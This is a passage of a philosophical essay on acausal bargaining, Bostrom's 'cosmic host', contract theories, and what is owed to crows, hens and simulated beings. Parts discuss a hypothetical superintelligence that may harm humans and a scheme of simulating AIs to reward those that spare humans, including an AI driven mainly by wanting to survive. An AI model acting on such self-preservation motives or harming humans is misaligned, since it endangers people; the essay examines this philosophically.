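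The reviewer of Critch's post suspects that humans may not be advanced enough to count among the "others" whom acausal norms protect. The reviewer also mentions that our treatment of animals may have already marked us as defectors, whom other agents are free to treat badly. A rule of unconditional kindness would still protect us, but the conditional rule that a causal reasoner needs might not. If the conditional rule applied to every creature, crows would lose their protection too, since they raid other birds' nests. A more reasonable version would apply only to agents that can understand the rule, which makes it stricter for humans than for crows.

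Two decades after his simulation paper, Bostrom returned to these questions in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), a draft written largely as a list of claims. He argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more powerful beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. It might include simulators, galactic civilisations, superintelligences or gods. Its members might follow common norms, either because advanced minds come to want similar things or because they coordinate by predicting one another. He thinks we have reason to respect such norms and to build any superintelligence to be a "good cosmic citizen". Some of these reasons are moral, but he also thinks that how we are treated may depend on how well we conform.

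The norms might give some members more say than others. Bostrom lists several possible schemes, including one vote per person, one per civilisation, one per joule of available energy, and extra votes for the powerful or for those who came first. The choice of scheme can reverse the result. Suppose one civilisation controls 90 units of energy and wants to dismantle its small neighbours, while 90 small civilisations control a tenth of a unit each and want it to leave them alone. The small civilisations win by 90 votes to 1 if each civilisation gets one vote, but lose by 90 to 9 if votes are allocated by energy. Crows have no vote under either scheme, and would have one under "one person one vote" only if the host regarded them as persons.

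Bostrom says we shouldn't insist on the scheme that seems fairest to us if the cosmic order is different. That is prudent, since beings with more energy can do more to reward or harm us. But an agent that weights norms by power has a reason to please those above it, and will be kind to those below only if the powerful want that. In the three-agent chain, a vote taken before the agents knew their places would favour kindness, because kindness is worth 4 to an agent equally likely to be at the top or in the middle. Once the top agent knew its place, it would vote against kindness, and it would win if votes were weighted by power.

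Bostrom recognises a version of this problem, noting that some prudential reasons for following cosmic norms may depend on uncertainty that a better-informed humanity would no longer have. A moral being might therefore prefer us to make certain choices now, while we are still behind a "veil of ignorance". For a human deciding how to treat animals, this is a reason to commit early, but early commitments also make agents vulnerable to threats and to mistakes about what the host wants.

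How much an agent sacrifices by being kind also depends on what it values. Bostrom observes that people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. An agent with such preferences would lose little by giving away its last few galaxies, and would give up a good deal to guard against having none. A paperclip-maker wants the hundredth galaxy as much as the first. So humans who controlled a superintelligence might find it easier to follow Good's rule than a paperclip-maker would, provided they still thought someone might be above them.

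The LessWrong post *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that Bostrom's argument rests on a "ladder" of assumptions, each depending on the ones below it. According to a summary of the post, the argument needs better support for its assumptions about what advanced AIs would want, whether aliens are rational and inclined to expand, and whether alien and artificial minds come to think alike. The last assumption is especially important for animals. Without it, many powerful beings may exist but share no norm about the weak, and anyone who wanted to please them would again have to guess what each one wanted.

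## Whether anything is owed, and to whom

Someone who feeds crows to please a Corvid-god may be acting prudently. It doesn't follow that feeding the crows is right, or that anyone would have a grievance if the feeding stopped. An act is prudent if it serves the agent's interests, but it may be right whether or not it serves them. A directed duty goes beyond rightness because it is owed to someone in particular, whom the agent wrongs by breaking it.

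Suppose a man promises to water his neighbour's ferns while she is abroad. Keeping the promise is prudent, because she feeds his cat when he travels, and it is also right. He owes the watering to her, not to the ferns, although the ferns get the water. If they die, she can complain, and he should apologise to her. She could also have released him from the promise. In the eighteenth century, Immanuel Kant put animals in roughly the same position as the ferns. He thought that people had duties *regarding* animals but owed those duties to themselves, because cruelty to animals dulls the sympathy that people need in dealing with one another.

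If we had a bargain with a Corvid-god, we would owe the god and not the crows, just as a promise to look after a neighbour's ferns is owed to the neighbour. The god could release us from the bargain because it had lost interest in crows, or in exchange for an extra star, and we would then wrong nobody by shooting crows. Anyone who finds this hard to believe must think either that we owed something to the crows all along, or that shooting them is wrong for some reason other than a debt.

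It is doubtful whether we could owe anything even to the god. A god that predicted perfectly would never pay people who were going to torment crows, so nobody could cheat it. A god that was right about only 90% of the tormentors would pay the other 10% and get nothing for it, but a bad prediction is not a broken promise. If a woman plans a garden party for Saturday because her neighbour always mows his lawn on Friday, he doesn't wrong her by leaving the grass long. He would wrong her if he had told her that he would mow it. A promise invites somebody to rely on it, and we can't send invitations to another history. (We could write one for a god to predict, but we would never know whether it had done so, or whether it had accepted.)

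### Justice and the power to resent

In *Of Justice* (1751), David Hume argued that the rules of property and promise-keeping bind us only because they are useful. He tested this by imagining conditions in which they would be useless. If nature supplied everything in abundance, nobody would bother to divide it up, just as nobody owns the air. After a shipwreck, people seize whatever will save them without asking whose it is.

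He then imagines a species living among us that is rational, but so weak in body and mind that it could never make us feel the effects of its resentment. "The laws of humanity" would bind us to treat these creatures gently, but justice wouldn't restrain us, and they could keep only what we let them. He adds that this is plainly our situation with animals. As *Hume on Resentment* points out, such creatures could obey us, hand over their possessions and resent their inferior position, yet still be neither parties to the conventions that create rights nor beneficiaries of them.

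The description also fits humans living under a superintelligence. By Hume's reasoning, it would owe us no justice, and only compassion would restrain it. The laws of humanity would therefore not protect us from an AI without compassion.

Hume's next examples show another danger, which is that the stronger party decides whether the weaker one can resist, and has a strong motive to decide wrongly. He says that Europeans' superiority over American Indians tempted them to see the Indians as people see animals, and to throw off justice and even humanity. He adds that men in many nations have reduced women to a similar slavery.

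On Hume's account, a powerful patron would not bring crows within the bounds of justice. If a Corvid-god were simulating us, it could make us feel its resentment, so we would have to deal justly with the god, but not with the crows. A god in another history would be completely cut off from us. Hume imagines a society cut off from all others, and says that the rules of justice would lose their force at its borders and spread further only as societies began to deal with one another to their mutual advantage. But his principle depends on the advantage, and supporters of acausal trade believe that there can be advantage without contact. If they are right, the principle extends justice to a god that we can never meet, but still not to crows.

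David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* is the best-known modern version of the idea of mutual advantage. He defends morality as a rational and impartial constraint on the pursuit of one's own interests. People who all pursue their own interests directly often all end up worse off than they need to be, so rational people would agree to restrain themselves. As Moore explains in *Gauthier's Contractarian Morality*, Gauthier starts from self-interested agents who don't care about one another's welfare, and tries to derive moral principles from premises that contain no morality.

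Such agents also need a reason to keep the agreement. Gauthier's answer is that it pays to be a "constrained maximiser", someone who cooperates with others of the same disposition and with nobody else. The payoffs in the earlier prisoner's dilemma show when this is true. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, and p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the chance that one of them mistakes an ordinary maximiser for a cooperator and gets exploited. Compared with mutual defection, cooperating gains 2 points, exploiting someone gains 4, and being exploited loses 1. Constraint therefore pays when

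2rp > 4rq + (1 − r)q.

If half the population is constrained, p must be more than two and a half times q. The agents therefore have to be fairly good at reading one another, and in an acausal bargain they would do this by predicting one another instead of reading faces.

A crow has no cooperation to offer, so the 2 on the left becomes zero and the condition fails however well the agents read each other. Gauthier's agreement leaves crows out because self-interested agents have no reason to include those who bring them no advantage. Eggers, in *Applied ethics*, warns against the common misreading that crows are left out merely because they can't sign anything. The agreement is purely hypothetical, and requiring a signature would also leave out small children and perhaps patients in comas. Gauthier accepted that animals, and some people born with severe disabilities, fall outside a morality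 of this kind. A Corvid-god could offer cooperation on the crow's behalf, but the contract would then be with the god.

### Reciprocity without contact

In *Good and Real* (2006), Gary Drescher tries to extend the reasoning that leads near-copies to cooperate. Whichever choice is right for one of two similar players is also right for the other, and one player's cooperation entails the other's without causing it. Drescher thinks that this relation can ground moral reasons, and connects it with Kant's principle that one should act only on rules that one could will everybody to follow. The agent asks "How would I like it if others treated me that way?" instead of "What's in it for me?" Drescher's 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* begins by defending an assumption this argument needs, that a machine can make real choices even if everything it does is determined.

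Drescher's account could supply a reason for the meta-golden rule, but only while the players' choices stay linked. Unlike the predictor in Newcomb's problem, who gains nothing by being wrong, a player in a prisoner's dilemma gains two points by finding a way to defect while the other still cooperates. A defender can answer that looking for such a way is itself a choice, which the other player will make too. This is convincing for exact copies, but less so for a superintelligence and a human, because the superintelligence may find a way that the human could never have thought of.

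It is also hard to explain on this account what we owe a crow. In Drescher's argument, the answer to "How would I like it?" matters because we can infer from our own choice how agents like us will choose, including some who may have us in their power. Asking the question can also be a way of considering the crow's interests, but the argument doesn't rely on that. A crow never decides whether to spare us, so we can infer nothing about its conduct from our choice. If we owe kindness to anyone on this basis, we owe it to the other agents who face such choices, even though the crow benefits.

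If similar agents' choices entail one another, perhaps the agents also share the credit. In the discussion under his post, Matolcsi argued that if humans in luckier histories give an AI something in return for sparing us, their decision is correlated with our own willingness to do the same, so in a sense our decision partly saves us. Soares compared this to a child who sees a fireman carry a woman out of a burning building and says he would do the same if he were as big and strong. Soares said that the child and the fireman may reason a little alike, but the child deserves vanishingly little of the credit.

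Mitchell Porter asked whether Soares meant that the child was responsible to some tiny degree. Soares replied that he had intended the comparison as a *reductio ad absurdum*, and had left the degree of absurdity slightly vague. He added that the analogy would have been closer if the fireman had been saving the child. Porter thought that the child deserved none of the credit at all, because it belongs to the agent who makes the decision, or perhaps to the algorithm that the agent used, but not to other agents who run the same algorithm. Matolcsi accepted the comparison for rescuers from some distant and much wiser civilisation, but not for rescuers who are genetic copies of people alive today.

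Porter's view is easier to accept when the conduct is bad. Suppose a kind woman has a near-copy in another history who torments crows after a miserable week. Hardly anyone would hold the kind woman partly guilty. If similarity doesn't transmit blame, it is hard to see why it should transmit credit, even between exact copies. This is compatible with cooperating with copies, since an evidential reasoner can count a copy's good behaviour as a reason to behave well without claiming any thanks for it.

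People whom the survivors rescued would owe them gratitude. It would be odd for the rescued to reply that they had already settled the debt because they would have done the same. Yet Greenblatt's insurance pool relies on something close to that reply, because the members who lose contribute only their willingness to help.

### Deals that nobody made

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to debts of this kind in the 1970s, arguing that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weak one. Suppose a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he didn't know its value. If he learns on Tuesday that it is valuable, nobody can make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that he would have agreed on Monday.

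The survivors in the insurance pool and the victim of a counterfactual mugging after the coin lands heads are in the same position as the man with the painting. Each would have agreed to pay before learning something that they now know. Under updateless decision theory, it may still be rational for them to pay, but that doesn't mean they owe anyone the money.

Parfit's hitchhiker, another standard puzzle, separates the question of whether to pay from the question of whether payment is owed. A driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her when they arrive. Once in town, the traveller could keep his money. An updateless agent pays, for the same reason that it pays in the counterfactual mugging. But the traveller has had his ride, and if he promised to pay for it, he owes the driver the money whether or not his decision theory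 recommends paying. The victim of the mugging has received nothing and promised nothing, so the mugger, unlike the driver, could not complain about not being paid.

Two of Matolcsi's commenters discussed whether an earlier plan should bind a later choice, without appealing to what the traveller owes the driver. Anthony DiGiovanni says he cares only about the real world and sees no independent reason why it should. Wei Dai finds this puzzling, because the later self knows more, and it seems wrong for a decision theory to make people want to overrule their better-informed selves. DiGiovanni answers that the knowledge changes the incentives. In the desert, the traveller was better off if the driver expected him to pay, but at the cash machine he is better off keeping his money. Wei Dai also says he no longer fully endorses updateless decision theory. If his future self follows it, he expects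 that to be because his future self thinks it right, not because he committed himself today.

There are also too many hypothetical deals for all of them to be binding. Almost anyone would agree to stand on one leg at noon next Tuesday for a million dollars, but nobody is obliged to do it, because nobody has made the offer. Those who think we are bound by what we would have agreed to must therefore say when the imagined agreement takes place. A deal made before anyone knew whether humans or crows would come to dominate the Earth might protect crows, but one made a century ago would not.

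John Rawls's choice of moment is the most influential. As Peter Carruthers describes it in *Contractualism and Animals*, rational agents choose the rules of morality from behind a "veil of ignorance", knowing the general truths of psychology and economics but not their own particular qualities, such as how intelligent they are. Even if the veil also hid their species, they would still know that they are rational agents. In lecture notes called *Contractualism on animals (1)*, Carruthers concludes that a contract made on self-interested grounds gives moral standing to all rational agents and to nobody else. On his working assumption that no animals are rational in the relevant sense, someone behind the veil might turn out to be a crow's remote descendant with a civilisation of its own, but not a crow, so even a veil that hid species would protect the Corvid-god before any actual bird.

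### A trustee or a god

T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), bases morality on justification rather than on advantage, as Gauthier does. Roughly, an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it could reasonably be rejected by someone who is also looking for principles that others could accept. A person can object to a principle because of what it would do to them, however little they have to offer in return. Crows can't object to principles, but Scanlon considers whether a trustee could object for them.

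A trustee and an animal's god both speak for the crow, but the trustee has no wishes of its own in the matter and may consider only what is good for the crow. If we offered a star in exchange for permission to shoot crows, a god could accept it, but a trustee would have to refuse. The trustee also needn't exist or have any power to reward or punish, because it is a way of asking what someone could fairly say on the crow's behalf. So nobody has to estimate how many histories contain one, and hens can have a trustee as easily as crows can.

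But somebody has to decide which creatures get trustees. Carruthers argues in his notes that agents who tried to agree on rules in Scanlon's way, without relying on prior beliefs about the moral standing of animals, would not give animals basic rights. A trustee would change the result, but appointing one for crows and not for ferns already assumes that crows matter in a way that ferns don't. The natural explanation is that a crow can suffer, so things can go badly from its own point of view, and though this is a good explanation, it doesn't come from the contract.

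In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), Stephen Darwall ties obligation to the standing to hold someone to account. He imagines a person whose foot is under somebody else's. The person could point out that the pain is bad, so anyone who can relieve it has a reason to. Or the person could demand that the other move, which assumes the authority to demand it. Darwall thinks obligations depend on this kind of authority. The victim has a special standing to complain and to forgive, and the moral community as a whole may also blame wrongdoers.

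A robber with a gun can make people hand over their wallets without having any right to them. A simulator that can switch off our world has more power than the robber, but that power alone doesn't make us answerable to it. A god in another history has an even weaker claim, since it can't address a demand to us at all.

A crow can't make demands either, or none that presuppose any authority. On Darwall's view, the moral community can still demand that people treat crows decently, which is enough for a real obligation without a god. It is less clear that we would owe this obligation to the crow, because it might be that only a being able to demand its due can be owed anything. But most people believe that they could wrong a newborn baby, who can't demand anything. A guardian may sue on a baby's behalf, and the money still belongs to the baby. If a baby can be owed something that a guardian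 claims for it, then a crow's inability to make demands doesn't show that it can't be owed something that a trustee claims for it.

### Duties to the dead

Nothing we do can affect animals' gods in other histories, and the same is true of the dead. Suppose a dying woman asks a friend to publish her last poems. He promises he will, but after the funeral he burns them to save himself the trouble. If he wrongs her, then people can have duties to someone they can no longer affect.

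George Pitcher argued in *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984) that such a person can be a victim. On his view, the friend harms the woman as she was when she was alive. She had an interest in the fate of her poems, and by burning them he makes it true that her hopes were going to come to nothing. This doesn't require any influence to travel back in time. Pitcher compares this to the world being destroyed during the next president's term, which would make it true now that the current president is the second-to-last, even though nothing has yet happened to make anybody think so.

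But we can explain why burning the poems seems wrong without supposing that it wrongs the dead. We remember the woman as she was and feel indignant for her, though no one is left to suffer the injury. The living also have good reasons to keep promises to the dying, since they would like others to respect their own wishes when they die. On this view the friend has a duty regarding the woman, much as the man in the first example had a duty regarding the ferns, but he owes it to the living.

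A secret promise is a problem for the second view. If nobody else knew about the poems, burning them wouldn't weaken anyone's trust in promises, but many people would still think the friend had let *her* down. Someone who denies that the dead can be wronged has to say that this reaction is a useful habit applied where it no longer serves its purpose. That may be true, but people would accept this explanation only after deciding that the dead can't be owed anything.

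If Pitcher is right, we might harm a Corvid-god in the same way. If the god hopes that no crow anywhere will suffer, anyone who torments a crow makes it true that this hope was vain, even though the god never hears of it. But a case from Derek Parfit should make us hesitate. Someone meets a sick stranger on a train, hopes that she will recover, and never hears of her again. Years later she recovers. It is hard to believe that her recovery makes the well-wisher's life go better, or that her death would have made it go worse. A god's hopes about crows in other histories seem more like hopes for a stranger than like a poet's hopes for her own work.

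The poet's friend is also bound because she asked him, he agreed, and she died relying on him. He can no longer affect her, but she was able to affect him, so he knows whom he owes and what she wanted. Without that contact, the duty is much weaker. According to ancient tradition, Virgil wanted the *Aeneid* burnt, and few readers feel they wrong him by reading it. A Corvid-god has never asked us for anything. Duties to the dead may show that we can owe something to someone we can't reach, but they don't show that we can owe a total stranger something just because the stranger wants it.

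An earlier self is similarly out of reach. Matolcsi wanted to commit his future self to paying for simulations, and Wei Dai asked what moral force such a commitment would have. He suggested that people might keep it out of moral uncertainty, in case they owed something to their former selves, but he doubted that people in the future would think this way. Also, someone who has been promised something can usually release the other person from the promise, so if Matolcsi made the promise only to himself, his later self can cancel it.

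### A crow without a patron

Imagine two equally clever species of bird. The first has powerful heirs in some histories. The second has a beak so badly suited to making tools that it has no such heirs in any history, and no other powerful being cares what happens to it. Under a purely bargaining account of morality, we have reason to be gentle with the first species but not the second, even though both are equally sensitive to pain.

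In classical Athens, a resident foreigner had to have a citizen as a patron. A foreigner without one might have been less safe, but it would be absurd to conclude that beating him did him no wrong. If the bargaining account is supposed to tell us who matters, it makes the same mistake about the second bird.

A supporter of bargaining might say that every bird has a patron, since some of the civilisations that cooperate in the way Oesterheld describes probably care about everything that can suffer. This may well make the second bird safer, but it would lose its standing if the last of those civilisations stopped caring. And if the only power that took an interest in the bird enjoyed seeing it in pain, a bargain with that power would be a reason to hurt it.

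In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates raises the general form of this difficulty when he asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. If a Corvid-god wants crows spared because they can suffer, then their suffering was already a reason to spare them before the god wanted it. If crows matter only because the god wants them spared, then they don't matter in themselves.

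The best reply for the bargaining account is the weaker claim that patrons might explain why powerful agents who care nothing for birds would leave them alone. The birds' capacity to suffer explains why those agents should. Similarly, a police force makes people safer but doesn't create their right not to be robbed. The second bird then has the same standing as the first but worse protection. This seems right, and the bargain is still useful, since an AI that cares nothing about suffering might respond to a reward. But the reply gives up on deriving morality from bargaining, because the bargain provides only a prudent reason to do what was already right.

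A harder-headed defender could deny that we owe the second bird anything and still condemn people who torment it. Hume takes something like this position, since his laws of humanity require gentle treatment of creatures that have no claim in justice, and those laws apply to both birds. This avoids the worst conclusion, because an act can be wrong without violating anyone's rights. But it also means that if someone breaks the second bird's wing out of boredom, the bird has no more of a complaint than a fern would, and many people will find that hard to accept when the bird is screaming.

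### What simulators owe

Simulators are a clearer test case than crows because one side has all the power and there may be no patron. Simulators can also affect the beings they create, so no unusual theory of obligation is needed. If an AI in one of Matolcsi's simulations reads his offer and spares its humans because of it, he owes it ten planets for the same reason that the traveller owes the driver money. It is less obvious what simulators owe to beings who made no deal.

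The blogger Philosophy Bear asks whether our simulators, if we have any, must be bad people. He sets a low standard, by which a good person doesn't seriously harm others without a strong enough justification. He then imagines a simulator answering a complaint about how much suffering our world contains. She asks whether the complainant would rather never have existed, since that was the only alternative. She explains that her budget is limited and that she would lose it if she spent it on creating a paradise instead of on her research. She adds that she has made sure every life is worth living, or at least that the good in human experience outweighs the bad. Philosophy Bear thinks this defence is coherent, though whether it succeeds depends on one's ethical views.

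The simulator can keep the second of her two assurances while breaking the first. Suppose she creates a hundred people. Ninety have lives worth 2 units each to them, and the other ten have lives that are worse than nothing by 10 units each. The total is 180 − 100 = 80 units, which satisfies the second assurance, but the ten bad lives break the first. If she owes something to each person, she has to put things right with each of the ten, and giving more to the other ninety won't do that.

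Matolcsi's rule is stricter and applies to each individual. He says we should do everything in our power to ensure that all the beings we create end up happy to have been created. If simulated people had to be conscious, he would give those who had suffered badly an afterlife good enough to make them grateful in the end. In the example, each of the ten would need an afterlife worth more than 10 units. The rule also covers the AI, even if it refuses to cooperate. Its makers can't replace it with an actor or an unconscious puppet, because a conscious AI in base reality could then infer that it was not in a simulation.

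The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who conceive a child only because a rich man has paid them to produce a slave for him. The child's life is worth living, and without the contract there would have been no child. The child may be glad to exist and still have a serious complaint against the parents. So a simulator can't settle whether she has wronged her subjects by asking whether they would rather never have existed. If she controls their minds, she can also easily fake their gladness, and editing them until they thanked her would not compensate them. Matolcsi recognises some of these problems. He notes that not everyone believes every harm can be compensated, and that it may be hard to guarantee gratitude while leaving people free.

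His own plan may also break the rule. An AI that wants only to survive would have at most a one-in-four chance of doing so if it harmed the humans unnecessarily. That gamble may still be better for the AI than never existing. But at least three-quarters of the AIs that took it would be switched off, and an AI that wanted above all to go on living is unlikely to be glad when that happens. The plan keeps the rule only if it is enough that each AI had good prospects when its makers created it. Philosophy Bear suspects that most people, unlike the ancient philosopher Epicurus, would on reflection think death is bad for the one who dies. If they are right, a simulator needs a justification for every mind she switches off.

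The simulator might appeal to consent. Philosophy Bear suggests that we may have agreed to enter this world, or that our simulator knows we would have agreed if she had explained everything. The second possibility is another hypothetical contract, but it is better than the one about the painting. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who would have consented, because nobody can ask the patient and the operation is for the patient's own good. A simulator can't ask people before they exist either, but she can ask them afterwards and let them leave. If she never does, the surgeon's justification soon stops applying to her. It also doesn't apply to a simulation she runs for her own entertainment.

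Philosophy Bear also gives a selfish reason for treating simulated beings well. Our simulators may be humanity's descendants, with values much like ours. If we mistreat the beings we simulate, that is evidence that people with such values do so, and therefore that our own simulators will mistreat us. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that our simulators are cruel if humans are kind to their creations, and a 30% chance if humans are cruel, and that cruel simulators would make things 100 units worse. An evidential reasoner would then expect an outcome 10 units worse if humans are cruel than if they are kind.

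That reason is prudential, and it doesn't depend on whether the simulated beings suffer. If people tortured simulated beings they believed to be conscious, this would reflect just as badly on their character even if the beings felt nothing. If the simulators were known to be aliens with very different values, the reason would disappear, but the simulated beings would still suffer. Whatever a simulator owes them must depend on what she does to them, not on what her conduct suggests about someone else.

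People who accept Matolcsi's rule already depart from Hume and Gauthier, since simulated beings can't make their creators feel their resentment and may have nothing to offer them. The rule isn't limited to computer simulations either, so it also applies to hens, which farmers create. We don't create wild crows, so whatever we owe them must have some other basis. A hen can't look back on her life and judge whether she is glad of it, so a trustee would have to judge for her. If she is a broiler chicken who spends her whole short life in confinement, the trustee might well decide that she would not be glad of it. In that case the people who bred her have failed her, whether or not a god of hens exists in any other history.
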